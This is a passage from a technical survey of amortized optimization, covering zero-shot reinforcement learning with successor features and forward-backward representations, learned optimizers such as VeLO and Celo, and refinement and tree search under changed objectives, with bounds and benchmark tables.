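| B (stored) | (7, 5) | 7 | 12 | 5 |
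| C (not stored) | (0, 9) | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If the prices change to (0, 1), the agent picks B and scores 5, while C would have scored 9. Because the agent compares the stored policies again in every state, it can beat all of them by switching partway through, but nothing guarantees this.

Barreto and colleagues also bounded the loss by the distance from the new weights to the nearest stored ones. With exact successor features it is at most

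2·φ_max·min‖w − wⱼ‖/(1 − γ)

where φ_max is the largest length of a feature vector. With γ = 0.9 and φ_max = 1, the bound in this example is 20, although no return at prices (0, 1) can exceed 10. A stored policy for prices within 0.1 of the new ones would reduce it to 2. The bound is therefore more useful for deciding which policies to store than for predicting the loss.

Suppose a third good acquires a price, but nobody recorded its output as a feature. If it never appears in the same step as the other two goods, the regression returns (0, 0), and every policy scores zero. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni et al., 2025) points out this extreme case. Partial overlap may be worse, because if the third good often appears alongside the first, the regression will tend to put a positive weight on the first, and the agent will competently produce the first good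 instead of the third.

Universal successor features replace the list of stored policies with a single network ψ(s, a, w), trained on many values of w. The agent takes the action that maximizes ψ(s, a, w)·w. If the network generalizes well enough from its training values, it could produce something close to C when given w = (0, 1), even if that value was not among them.

### Forward-backward representations

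Successor features still require somebody, or some other training procedure, to choose φ. Forward-backward representations, from *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, learn the features and the policies together. They start from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the discounted number of future visits to s′ that a policy can expect after taking action a in s. A full table of these visits would be enormous, so two networks approximate it:

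M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′)·ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data, and z selects one policy from a family. F describes where the policy will go from the present state, and B describes the states it might reach. Multiplying the visits by the rewards and adding up gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·Σ ρ(s′)B(s′)r(s′)

The sum depends only on the reward and serves as the task vector. Computing it only requires averaging B(s′)r(s′) over a sample of states. The agent then sets z to this vector and takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. Training uses no real rewards, and random values of z stand in for tasks. For robots with continuous actions, another network predicts the maximizing action, so the action choice is amortized as well.

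The method covers every reward in principle, but Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) note in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that an exact factorization in a continuous space would need infinitely long vectors. With vectors of length d, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the d outputs of B.

A few good features can still cover many tasks. On a ring of n positions, where the agent moves left or right, the sine and cosine of its angle are enough for it to reach any position optimally, because a weighted sum of the two can peak anywhere on the ring. In a maze, however, a weighted sum of the x and y coordinates only rewards going as far as possible in one direction. Touati and colleagues found that agents using successor features built on such coordinates failed to reach goals inside the maze.

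### Three sources of error

Di Ventura and colleagues bound the loss of all these methods by a sum of three terms, which they call inference, reward and approximation error.

Inference error arises when the agent can't search all policies. In the example with two goods, the entire loss of 4 is of this kind. If the permitted answers are the stored policies, B is the best of them, so the amortization gap is zero and the 4 points are an approximation gap. If any policy is permitted, the same 4 points are an amortization gap. (The framework's "approximation error" is something else, as explained below.)

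Reward error is the part of the reward that the task vector omits, such as the price of the third good. It enters the bound for successor features as 2·max|r − φ·w|/(1 − γ), the same expression that bounded the damage from replacing one reward with another. This is what Bayer and colleagues called a conditioning gap, because rewards with the same task vector must share a policy. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proved that the best shared policy is optimal for the average of those rewards. This follows because a fixed policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over several rewards equals its return under their average.

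Approximation error is the error in the learned networks, such as ψ or F, and is closest to the ordinary amortization gap. Di Ventura and colleagues classify the effect of a shift in rewards as approximation error for universal successor features and forward-backward representations. For a list of stored policies, the same shift appears as inference error, because the list lacks the policies that the new rewards need.

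They measured all three terms in a grid of four rooms with 104 states, small enough to compute every quantity exactly. The features for the successor methods marked which block of the grid the agent was in, so more features meant smaller blocks. Adding features eventually removed the reward error, but with a fixed number of stored policies it increased the inference error, since the same policies had to cover a larger space of weights. Universal successor features had no inference error, but their approximation error was much larger than that of the stored policies and grew with the number of features. The methods had similar total errors.

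Forward-backward representations have no reward error in this accounting. Their inference error includes the error from factorizing the visits only approximately into F and B, which Di Ventura and colleagues acknowledge is closely related to the reward error of the other methods.

Accepting one kind of error can be worthwhile if it reduces another. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) simplifies the method by learning the future visits of only the policy that collected the data. The agent chooses the action that would be best if that policy took over afterwards. This one-step improvement doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, even with perfect networks. Yet in tests that included 10 control domains, the networks came far closer to their intended targets, and zero-shot performance was 24% higher on average than with the original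 method. The visits of one fixed policy are probably much easier to learn than those of a family of policies that keeps changing during training.

### Comparison with agents trained on the reward

In the first systematic comparison, Touati and colleagues trained forward-backward representations and ten versions of successor features on recorded movements without rewards, then revealed 13 tasks in a maze and on three simulated walking robots. For most tasks, the agents received 10,000 reward samples. The researchers compared the results with those of TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they trained separately for each task on the same recordings with the rewards included.

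Forward-backward representations reached 81% of the reference score on average, and 85% on one of the three sets of recordings. The best successor features, built from Laplacian eigenfunctions, reached 74%. These eigenfunctions generalize the sine and cosine of the ring to other environments. Most other features worked on some robots and failed on others. The reference learned only from the same recordings and scored poorly on some of them, so these percentages don't measure the distance to the true optimum.

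The results also depend on good data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) found that forward-backward representations overestimate the value of actions missing from their data. As the datasets became smaller and less varied, the predicted values rose, although the policies' actual returns were low. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward move from a maze dataset. The standard agent reached neither of two goals, while a version trained to give low values to actions missing from the data reached both.

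Images can cause a similar problem. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that forward-backward representations and HILP did much worse with images than with joint positions and speeds. HILP learns features in which the distance between two states reflects how long it takes to get from one to the other. In one walking-robot task with images, HILP's predicted rewards still tracked the true returns well, but its predicted values did not. This suggests that HILP represented the task correctly and that the drop in performance came from approximation error.

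Success rates don't always drop with images. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard version of HILP succeeded in 33.4% of trials with images and 31.1% without.

### Finding a better task vector

None of these scores measures how good the best policy in the family is. Sikchi and colleagues tested this by keeping the trained networks fixed and searching for a better z on each task. The search adjusts only the hundreds of numbers in z, far fewer than the policy network's millions of weights. Cremer and colleagues measured an encoder's amortization gap in much the same way.

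Across four pretrained models and 64 tasks, the search improved performance by 10–40% within a few tens of practice episodes, so the families contained better policies than the ones the agents had selected. If the permitted answers are the policies in the family, this improvement directly measures the amortization gap. The true gap may be larger, since the search may have missed the best z.

In October 2026, Tu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the regression that computes the task vector. Least squares minimizes the average error over all sampled states. If only a few states have a high reward, it can fit the many unrewarded states well and still rank the important ones wrongly. Their bound on the loss multiplies the largest error in the reconstructed reward by the difference between the states that the chosen policy and the optimal policy visit. The loss is zero if either factor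 is zero, so a badly reconstructed reward does no harm if it leads to the same behavior as the optimal policy.

BLS starts from the least-squares value of z and adjusts it so that high-reward states have higher predicted rewards than other states, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting value. This takes about a second and needs no practice in the environment. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, averaged over five kinds of features, BLS raised the success rate from 28.7% to 35.1%. With HILP features it reached 39.1%, compared with 31.1% for least squares and 37.7% for an agent trained directly to reach goals.

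The clearest evidence comes from a maze task in which Tu and colleagues varied the number of HILP features but kept the number of reward samples fixed:

| Number of features | Success with least squares | Success with BLS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.9% | 84.7% |
| 50 | 74.3% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 59.2% | 87.5% |
| 200 | 25.3% | 82.1% |
| 500 | 9.2% | 79.6% |
| 1,000 | 22.0% | 82.7% |

Each row uses the same trained networks and varies only the task vector. At 500 features, the model already contained a policy that succeeded about 80% of the time, but least squares selected one that almost always failed. Reporting only the 9.2% would have made the policies look ineffective.

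No single method finds the best vector on every task. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) searches for a vector that gives a high return, correcting for the difference between the states in the recordings and those the policy would visit. Tu and colleagues compared this search with least squares on the same forward-backward model. The averages were almost equal (40.2% and 40.8%). On a task of manipulating several household objects, the search succeeded 33.5% of the time, compared with 7.6% for least squares, but it did worse in several mazes.

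Using practice episodes to adjust the vector z doesn't always improve performance. When Tu and colleagues gave the two search methods from Sikchi and colleagues 20 episodes per task, the methods averaged 20.8% and 27.7%, both below the least-squares z they started from. A likely reason is that these tasks give a reward only for success, so a few failed episodes contain little information about which way to move z.

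### Overspecialized skills

One could avoid some of these problems by choosing a prior over the rewards that might arise at test time and training the features and policies directly to maximize the average return under that prior. Ollivier showed how to do this for several priors that assume little about the tasks, including white noise, in which every state's reward is independent of the others.

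The optimal features are surprisingly narrow. In an environment where the agent can reach any state and stay there, with γ close to 1 and a single feature φ, the best policy goes to the state where φ is highest if the task vector is positive and lowest if it is negative. Training makes φ more extreme at those two states because the policies visit them most, and at the optimum φ is zero everywhere else. The agent therefore goes to whichever of the two states has the higher reward and ignores rewards elsewhere.

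In an environment with 100 states whose rewards are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a policy whose task vector is a single linear feature comparing two states can pick the better of the two. That state has an average reward of 0.56, while the best of all 100 averages about 2.5. No other single linear feature does better under this prior, so the gap is not a training failure. But if the task is to reach one of the other 98 states, the task vector is zero and gives the agent no information about where to go.

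Assuming that neighboring states have similar rewards moves the two chosen states further apart, where comparing them gives more information, but the problem remains. A prior consisting only of single goals instead requires the features to distinguish every possible goal. A single feature with a different value at each state can do this, but it won't work for more general rewards.

Ollivier attributes the narrow features to a mismatch between the prior and the tasks people care about. He suggests mixing priors with dense and sparse rewards, or penalizing policies whose returns vary widely between tasks, but says it is unclear how much mixing would help.

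## Learned optimizers on tasks they were not trained on

A policy that takes the objective as an input can fail on kinds of objectives it wasn't trained on. A system that evaluates the objective at run time should depend less on what its training covered. Learned optimizers, which are networks that train other networks, are a good test of this because people routinely use them on loss functions they weren't trained on, and they still get information about a new loss through its gradients.

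### How a learned optimizer works

Here the instance x is a training task: a dataset, a network to train and its random starting weights. The solution y is the set of trained weights, and f is the training loss. Gradient descent improves y by subtracting α∇f at each step. A learned optimizer subtracts the output of a small network u instead:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − u(hₜ; θ)

Here θ stands for the optimizer's own weights, and hₜ is a list of features computed from the gradients so far.

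*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. For each weight in the network being trained, the optimizer receives 39 numbers, including the gradient, the weight's current value, running averages of the gradient over roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and 11 numbers that encode how many steps have passed. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units turns these into a direction d and a magnitude m, and the weight changes by 0.001·d·e^(0.001m). The same network, with about 2,400 weights of its own, handles every weight separately, so it can train a network of any size.

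An outer training loop sets the optimizer's parameters, θ. It picks a task, runs the optimizer for hundreds or thousands of steps, and adjusts θ to improve the outer objective, usually the average training loss over the run. Backpropagating through thousands of updates gives very noisy gradients, so researchers typically run the optimizer twice, once with a random perturbation added to θ and once with the same perturbation subtracted from θ. They then move θ towards whichever version reached the lower loss.

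The outer loop therefore amortizes the optimization procedure rather than the answer. The taxi network learned routes, while a learned optimizer learns how to turn gradients into steps and needs a fresh gradient for each one. If someone replaces the loss function, the gradients come from the new loss from the first step on, so the optimizer should descend the new loss even if it is the old one reversed. A good chess network would keep choosing winning moves if its reward were reversed, and would therefore reliably lose under the new reward.

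A learned optimizer will probably be less competent on tasks it was not trained on. Its update rule u is not constrained to step downhill, and on unfamiliar gradients its steps may be too small, which slows progress, or too large, which makes the loss diverge.

### What stays fixed in the weights

The outer objective still shapes how a learned optimizer behaves after training. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained the learned optimizer VeLO at Google, using the loss at the last step as the outer objective. The user has to enter the number of steps in advance. During the run, the loss sometimes levels off or even rises, then drops steeply just before the end. This is good behavior under an outer objective that ignores intermediate losses, but anyone who stops the run early may get a poor model.

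The changes of objective that matter for a learned optimizer are therefore a different run length or a different measure of success. Metz and colleagues tested the first on 620 tasks by splitting 20,000 training steps across two VeLO runs. Continuing past the run length originally given to VeLO, without updating it, gave the worst final loss in 52% of the experiments. Increasing the run length when the extension began worked much better, and lost to a single uninterrupted run only 54% of the time. VeLO can be retargeted in this one respect because the run length is one of its inputs.

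VeLO's results also depend on the run length it is given as input. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) set this input to 100% or 75% of the time allowed. VeLO reached the target training loss in time only with the 75% setting when predicting clicks on advertisements, and only with the 100% setting when predicting properties of molecules.

Most outer objectives reward a low training loss, but users usually care about performance on new data. When Huang and colleagues trained image classifiers, their learned optimizers overfitted with the amount of data augmentation (random distortion of the training images) that suited AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimizer, and needed stronger distortion to do their best on new images. Of the results in these experiments, this comes closest to a learned optimizer competently pursuing the objective it was trained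 on when users want something else.

Rezk and colleagues found an exception to this pattern on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset. VeLO's training loss was more than twice Adam's (0.105 against 0.047), yet its loss on held-out images was the lowest of the six optimizers they compared. So the outer objective isn't the only influence on what kind of solution an optimizer finds.

### VeLO and its cheaper successors

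Training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip). On a benchmark of 83 small tasks, VeLO trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task, and more than four times as fast on about half of them.

Metz and colleagues report that their learned optimizer failed on some unfamiliar tasks, mostly in expected ways. It fell behind tuned baselines on models with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimizer that used a quarter of the batch size. On one materials science task, it worked very well for runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but its results got worse even in absolute terms from 200,000 steps on, which was the maximum length of the runs it had trained on. Its training didn't include reinforcement learning, where a simulated four-legged robot trained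 with it walked less well than one trained with Adam. With a different way of estimating gradients, the robot only learned to stand in place.

Training VeLO is worthwhile only if it saves enough on new tasks. Rezk and colleagues compared it with five standard optimizers at their default settings on four larger tasks, and VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one. They suggest that the 83-task benchmark was too similar to VeLO's training tasks.

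Later work used far less compute for training. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) trained an optimizer in 24 GPU-hours on only four tasks, all of them classifying 8 × 8 pixel images with a tiny network. They then tested it on 17 other tasks, including training language models, autoencoders and another learned optimizer. Each test run lasted 2,000 steps, as long as the longest run in Celo's training.

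They used two scores. The first divides the final loss of the best tuned Adam run by the final loss of the optimizer under test. The second divides the number of steps Adam took by the number the optimizer needed to reach the same loss, and is zero if the optimizer never reached that loss. On both scores, 1 means equal to tuned Adam. The table gives the average after dropping the top and bottom quarters of the runs. VeLO-S is a reduced version of VeLO, and the last three rows are earlier learned optimizers. All of them were trained on the same four tasks as Celo.

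| Optimizer | Final-loss score | Speed score |
|---|---|---|
| Celo | 1.20 | 1.86 |
| VeLO-S | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| AdaFac MLP | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| RNN MLP | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| NNAdam | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Dropping the worst quarter of runs could hide severe failures, but Celo had few. When Moudgil and colleagues counted only the shortfalls from Adam's final loss, across all runs, Celo's average was 0.01. The table doesn't show that Celo beats the original VeLO, which had far more training.

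Much of Celo's advantage came from task augmentation. In each training run, the outer loop draws a number τ between 0.001 and 1,000, divides the starting weights by τ, and multiplies the weights by τ whenever the network uses them. The network computes the same function, but its gradients are τ times as large and the right steps are 1/τ as large. With τ = 1,000, plain gradient descent with an unchanged learning rate would move the effective weights a million times too far. Augmentation thus gives four tasks a wide range of gradient scales. Without it, Celo's final-loss score was 1.07.

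Celo also contains a second network that adjusts the overall step size during the run. Without it, Celo scored 0.99, so the learned update rule by itself only matched tuned Adam.

In *Celo2* (February 2026), Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky trained an optimizer that leaves the step size to the user. They trained it in 4.5 GPU-hours on the same four tasks and rescaled its output so that the size of each update no longer depends on the network's raw output. It remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than its training tasks, and finished ahead of AdamW and VeLO. On an image task with 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in its training, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It also matched AdamW at learning Atari games, where VeLO stalled.

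Part of this success comes from a step that Celo2 borrows from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. The step reshapes each update to a weight matrix so that no single direction dominates it. One version of Celo2 differed from Muon only in applying this step to the learned update instead of a running average of gradients. On a language model with 124 million weights, the final losses were 3.35588 for Celo2 and 3.35636 for Muon, so the learned part added almost nothing, at least at the end of this run.

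ELO, from July 2026, changes the outer training. Huang and colleagues point out that most methods start every run from random weights, so the optimizer is trained repeatedly on the early steps and rarely reaches the late ones where it fails. ELO saves the state with the lowest loss in a run, just before the loss levels off or diverges, and starts 80% of later runs from a saved state. Using saved states from the outset made the outer training unstable, so ELO first uses regression to train the optimizer to imitate the updates of AdamW or Muon, then gradually shifts to training on the loss itself.

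The whole process takes less than seven GPU-hours. Huang and colleagues applied it to the simple 39-input design and to Celo2, then trained two kinds of ImageNet classifier for 50,000 steps:

| Optimizer | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| 39-input design | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| 39-input design with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
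| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The simple design gained the most, which suggests that much of its weakness on long runs came from too little training on them. Celo2 with ELO also had the lowest loss on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, ahead of Muon. At 1.3 billion weights, it beat plain Celo2, but Muon had the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones.

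*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October 2026) restricts the optimizer further. The optimizer can only sum averages of past gradients, with positive coefficients that a network chooses, so every step comes directly from the current task's loss. Its outer objective is the loss on held-out data. After less than one GPU-hour of training on runs of 160 steps, it remained stable for 100,000 steps on a small language model and reached a validation loss of 3.463, compared with 3.810 for Adam.

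Adam used its default settings in this comparison, and it also trained the input and output layers in the learned optimizer's runs. On a second language model, the learned optimizer reached a loss of 4.250 and Adam reached 4.268, but each step of the learned optimizer took 2.3 times as long. Adam would probably have done better given the same computing time.

### Guards

Running a standard optimizer alongside the learned one can limit the damage on unfamiliar tasks. In *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022) start both from the same weights, let each take ten steps, compare their losses on ten fresh batches of data, and keep the better result. The comparison uses the loss itself, so it adapts automatically to a new loss function. They wait ten steps because their learned optimizer typically raises the loss at first, and checking after every step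 would reject it too soon.

Without the guard, this optimizer, which was trained on runs of only 100 steps, began to diverge after about 1,000 steps even on its training task. On a type of network it hadn't trained on, it diverged almost immediately. With the guard, it kept its fast start where it had one and otherwise did about as well as the fallback, plain gradient descent on batches of data. On one task, the guarded optimizer eventually beat both the unguarded optimizer and the fallback by a wide margin.

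Vítků and colleagues proved that the guarded optimizer converges if the loss is bowl-shaped, with curvature between μ and B everywhere. In the simplest case, without random batches or the ten-step delay, a fallback gradient step of size 1/B lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2B). On such a loss, ‖∇f‖² is at least 2μ times the excess over the minimum, so each fallback step removes at least a fraction μ/B of the excess. The guard accepts the learned update only if it lowers the loss more than the fallback would, so the same rate holds for the combination.

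Neural network losses aren't bowl-shaped, and the proof assumes that the guard compares true losses. In one experiment, the guarded optimizer started to diverge after about 20,000 steps because the difference in loss between the two candidates had become smaller than the noise in ten batches. Larger samples solved this.

A guard also optimizes for a low loss ten steps from now. This would probably interfere with VeLO, which sometimes lets the loss rise for much longer than ten steps to reach a lower final loss.

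### Building in symmetries

Task augmentation teaches an optimizer by example that the scale of the weights shouldn't matter. *From Learning to Optimize to Learning Optimization Algorithms* (Castera and Ochs, 2024) instead builds such symmetries into the optimizer's design. It lists five properties that good hand-made algorithms tend to have. The algorithm should work with any number of variables, and its behavior shouldn't depend on the choice of origin, the order of the variables, their units, or any constant factor multiplying the objective.

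If the loss becomes 100 times as large, gradient descent takes steps 100 times as large, unless the user retunes the step size. Adam's steps stay the same size because it divides each gradient by a running average of the gradient's size. A learned optimizer with this kind of invariance built in behaves the same way on every rescaled version of a task, so training on one version is enough for all of them.

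Castera and Ochs applied this to BFGS, a classical method that estimates the curvature of the objective from how the gradient changes between steps. Many estimates are consistent with the observed changes, and BFGS chooses among them with a rule of thumb. Castera and Ochs replaced only this rule with a small network that satisfies all five properties, and set its starting weights so that the algorithm was exactly BFGS before training.

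Castera and Ochs trained their learned optimizer on 20 quadratic functions of 100 variables, for 40 steps each. Without retraining, it also beat BFGS on quadratics with 500 variables and on five other kinds of problem, including logistic regression on real data. Two older learned optimizers made slow progress or oscillated heavily on most of these. But the method needs exact gradients, and Castera and Ochs leave the noisy gradients of neural-network training to future work. Their convergence theorem also assumes that the curvature estimates stay within fixed bounds, which the design doesn't enforce.

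### Training for nearby distributions

The outer loop can also optimize directly for unfamiliar tasks. Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026), in *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, learn a step size for each of K iterations. They choose the step sizes that minimize average loss under the worst distribution within a distance ε of the training data, whereas ordinary training minimizes average loss on the training problems themselves. The distance measures how far the losses and gradients along the algorithm's path would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The distributions considered can therefore include problems that never occurred in training, which the frequency bound can't handle. As ε shrinks to zero, the method becomes ordinary training, and for very large ε it minimizes the loss on the worst possible problem.

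In tests on logistic regression, step sizes learned by ordinary training solved the most problems when the problems were familiar. On problems with rescaled features, their average loss didn't fall with more iterations, and the share of problems they solved to within 1% peaked early and then declined. The robust step sizes kept improving and eventually solved every unfamiliar problem to within 0.1%. In a second experiment, the ordinary step sizes solved many unfamiliar problems but apparently diverged on a few, which made their average performance poor.

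Ranjan and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, the robust method's expected loss exceeds the best average loss on the training problems by at most a constant times ε. The proof needs a sufficiently large ε, and the value it gives shrinks extremely slowly as the number of training problems grows. With ten iterations, halving that value would take roughly 2⁸⁹ times as many problems. In their experiments, they chose ε by cross-validation instead, so the guarantee may not cover the step sizes they tested.

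The method applies only to convex problems, where every local optimum is also a global one, and it learns only a fixed list of numbers. Ranjan and colleagues don't claim that such a list can replace methods that adjust their step size as they run.

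## Adding computation at run time to close the gap

A learned optimizer improves an arbitrary starting answer, while a semi-amortized map starts from a network's prediction and improves that. The amount of the prediction's error that the map's steps correct, under the training objective or a new one, depends on how far the steps can move the answer and how much the original training still influences them.

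### A guess followed by gradient steps

Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, applied this to the encoders from the earlier sections. The encoder proposes a mean and variance for each item, and 10 or 20 gradient steps then raise the ELBO for that item alone. During training, the gradient passes back through these steps to the encoder. With a single step, y₁ = y₀ − α∇f(y₀), the chain rule gives

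∂f(y₁)/∂y₀ = (I − αH)∇f(y₁)

where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of f at y₀. The factor I − αH measures how much a change in the guess still matters after the step. If one step removes nearly all the error from any starting point, this factor is close to zero and the encoder gets almost no training signal. Kim and colleagues met a related problem. Unless they limited the size of the gradients, some models came to rely so heavily on the steps that the encoder's own guesses were poor.

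One test used artificial sequences and fixed the decoder to the process that had generated them, so any improvement had to come from better inference. The ordinary encoder fell 2.14 nats short of the estimated true log-probability, and twenty gradient steps from a random start fell 2.70 nats short. Combining the two methods reduced the shortfall to 0.50 nats.

The gains on real text were smaller. On questions and answers from Yahoo, Kim and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that remain plausible at each position. It fell from 62.5 for an ordinary variational autoencoder to 60.4 with 20 steps. A warm start, with the encoder trained as if its guess were final, reached only 62.7. Adding 40 steps from a random start to an ordinary model after training lowered its perplexity by only 0.4, so most of the benefit required training with the steps in place. *Lagging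 Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) reported that this training took 10 to 15 times as long as training an ordinary model. On the Yahoo data, it took 53 hours instead of 5.

A 2026 study shows that a good guess can also lead to better final answers. The network in *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* infers the rules behind a fractal, and gradient steps then adjust the rules until the redrawn fractal matches the image. These are the results on familiar kinds of fractal, where an error of 0.023 corresponds to one pixel:

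| Method | Seconds per image | Error in the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Network's guess | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| Guess and 30 steps | 0.56 | 0.026 |
| Best of four random starts, 30 steps | 0.58 | 0.077 |
| Best of four random starts, 60 steps | 1.15 | 0.053 |

The random starts needed about 120 times as long to match the unrefined guess. After 1,000 steps, 75% of the refined guesses had an error of at most one pixel, compared with 34% for the random starts. More time didn't eliminate the difference, because many random starts had settled into poor local optima.

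Unexpectedly, the network with the smaller amortization gap was the worse starting point for further optimization. Training on the objective itself gave a better first guess (0.034) than regression on the true rules (0.055), but 1,000 optimization steps improved the first only to 0.030 and the second to 0.019. This is probably because regression places guesses near the true rules, which are a global optimum, while training on the objective pushes each guess towards the nearest local optimum.

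The same study comes close to directly testing a changed objective. The original objective compares how densely the fractal's points fall in each part of the image. Occupancy, a different objective, mostly measures whether the points cover a region at all. On 50 images of clothing, the network's guesses had an average occupancy error of 0.109. Refining them for 100 steps on the original objective reduced the error to 0.097, while 100 steps on occupancy reduced it to 0.045. A published optimizer designed for occupancy reached 0.067 after 1,000 steps and had a higher error than the occupancy-refined guesses on 48 of the 50 images. On handwritten digits, the refined guesses again had a lower average error than the optimizer, but they had the lower error on only 20 of 50 images.

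Replacing the objective in the refinement steps was enough to redirect the system without retraining. The resulting density error was more than three times that of the original guess, as expected when two objectives conflict. The experiment doesn't show how much the old guess contributed, because the two optimizers differ in more than their starting points. In the quadratic example, an untrained guess did just as well.

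### Tree search with a learned policy and value

Chess and Go moves have no gradient, so a planner has to use the extra computation to try out moves. *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, uses a network with two outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the policy output guides which branches the search explores, and the value output scores the positions where the search stops.

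Each simulation begins at the current position s and follows the move a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c·P(s, a)·√N(s)/(1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average score of the simulations that have gone through the move, P is the probability the policy gives it, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The second term favors moves that have high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network scores it, and the program adds it to the tree and includes the score in the average of every move that led there. If the game has ended, the actual result replaces the network's score. After a fixed number of simulations, the program plays the most visited move.

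Lookahead search at run time corrects many of the network's mistakes, which is why it added hundreds of Elo points to the chess networks. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the lookahead, rather than the earlier training, mainly determines how well such a program plays, but it assumes that the training and the lookahead share an objective.

If the objective changes but the network isn't retrained, search may only partly adapt the planner. Suppose a chess program has to play a variant in which the checkmated player wins, and someone reverses the results of finished games inside the search but leaves the network's value output unchanged. The program would probably still try to win material and attack the enemy king, because nearly all of its scores come from the network's estimates for unfinished games, which reflect the old objective. It would avoid giving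 checkmate only when the search could reach one.

### A bound for exact lookahead

For discounted rewards, one can calculate how quickly deeper search overcomes an outdated value function. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define an h-step lookahead policy as one that finds the best plan for

E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γʰV̂(sₕ)]

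takes the first action, and then plans again. The h rewards come from the new objective. V̂ is the learned value function, and the states where it applies are the leaves of the search. Let V∗ be the optimal value function under the new objective, and ε the largest difference between V̂ and V∗ in any state.

Planning one step ahead replaces V̂(s) with the highest available r + γE[V̂(s′)]. The reward is exact and the error at s′ is multiplied by γ, so the largest error shrinks from ε to at most γε. Applying this replacement h − 1 times gives a value function U with an error of at most γʰ⁻¹ε. Efroni and colleagues note that h-step lookahead is the same as one-step lookahead with U as the value function.

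The planner picks the wrong action only if U makes it look at least as good as the right one. U can overrate the state after the wrong action by at most γʰ⁻¹ε and underrate the state after the right action by the same amount. Both errors count γ times as much, so a single decision loses at most 2γʰε. The discounted regret is the sum of these losses, with a loss at step t weighted by γᵗ, and so

regret ≤ 2γʰε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γʰε/(1 − γ)

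With γ = 0.9, an error of ε = 10 can arise when V̂ is exact for the old reward and the new reward differs from it by up to 1 per step, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Steps of lookahead, h | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 180 |
| 5 | 118 |
| 10 | 70 |
| 20 | 24 |
| 50 | 1 |

If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 10, so ε is at most 10. With ε that large, the bound guarantees nothing until the search depth h reaches 29. With γ = 0.99, ε can be as large as 100, and h must reach 528. Without discounting, as in chess, the bound gives no guarantee at any depth, and the search stops relying on the learned value estimates only when it reaches the end of the game.

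The bound describes the worst case. Errors in V̂ do damage when the old objective ranks leaves in the wrong order. An error that is the same in every state is harmless, like a constant added to every reward.

### Why real search falls short of the bound

The derivation assumes that the planner considers every sequence of h actions. If there are few enough states to list, it can do this in time proportional to h by working backwards from the leaves. Otherwise, the time needed for a full search generally grows exponentially with h. Two actions per step give about a million sequences at h = 20 and about 10¹⁵ at h = 50. A chess position typically has around 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 900 sequences. According to *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020), AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in chess, and AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 in Go.

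A search this small has to be selective. Suppose its chosen action scores up to σ worse than the best one under the same h-step objective. Each decision can then lose a further σ, and the bound becomes

regret ≤ (2γʰε + σ)/(1 − γ)

Greater depth shrinks the first term but not the second. With γ = 0.9, a σ of 1 adds 10 to the bound at every depth. With a fixed number of simulations, σ may even grow with h, because those simulations have to cover many more sequences.

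After a change of objective, σ can be large because the old policy determines which moves the search explores. Suppose the new objective requires a move to which the old policy assigns a probability of 0.001. With c = 1, the second term of the selection formula gives this untried move a bonus of at most 0.028 during 800 simulations. AlphaGo Zero gives untried moves an initial Q of 0, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the favored moves have an average Q of 0.5, the search would need about 250,000 simulations before it tried the required move. It would then score the resulting position with the old value function.

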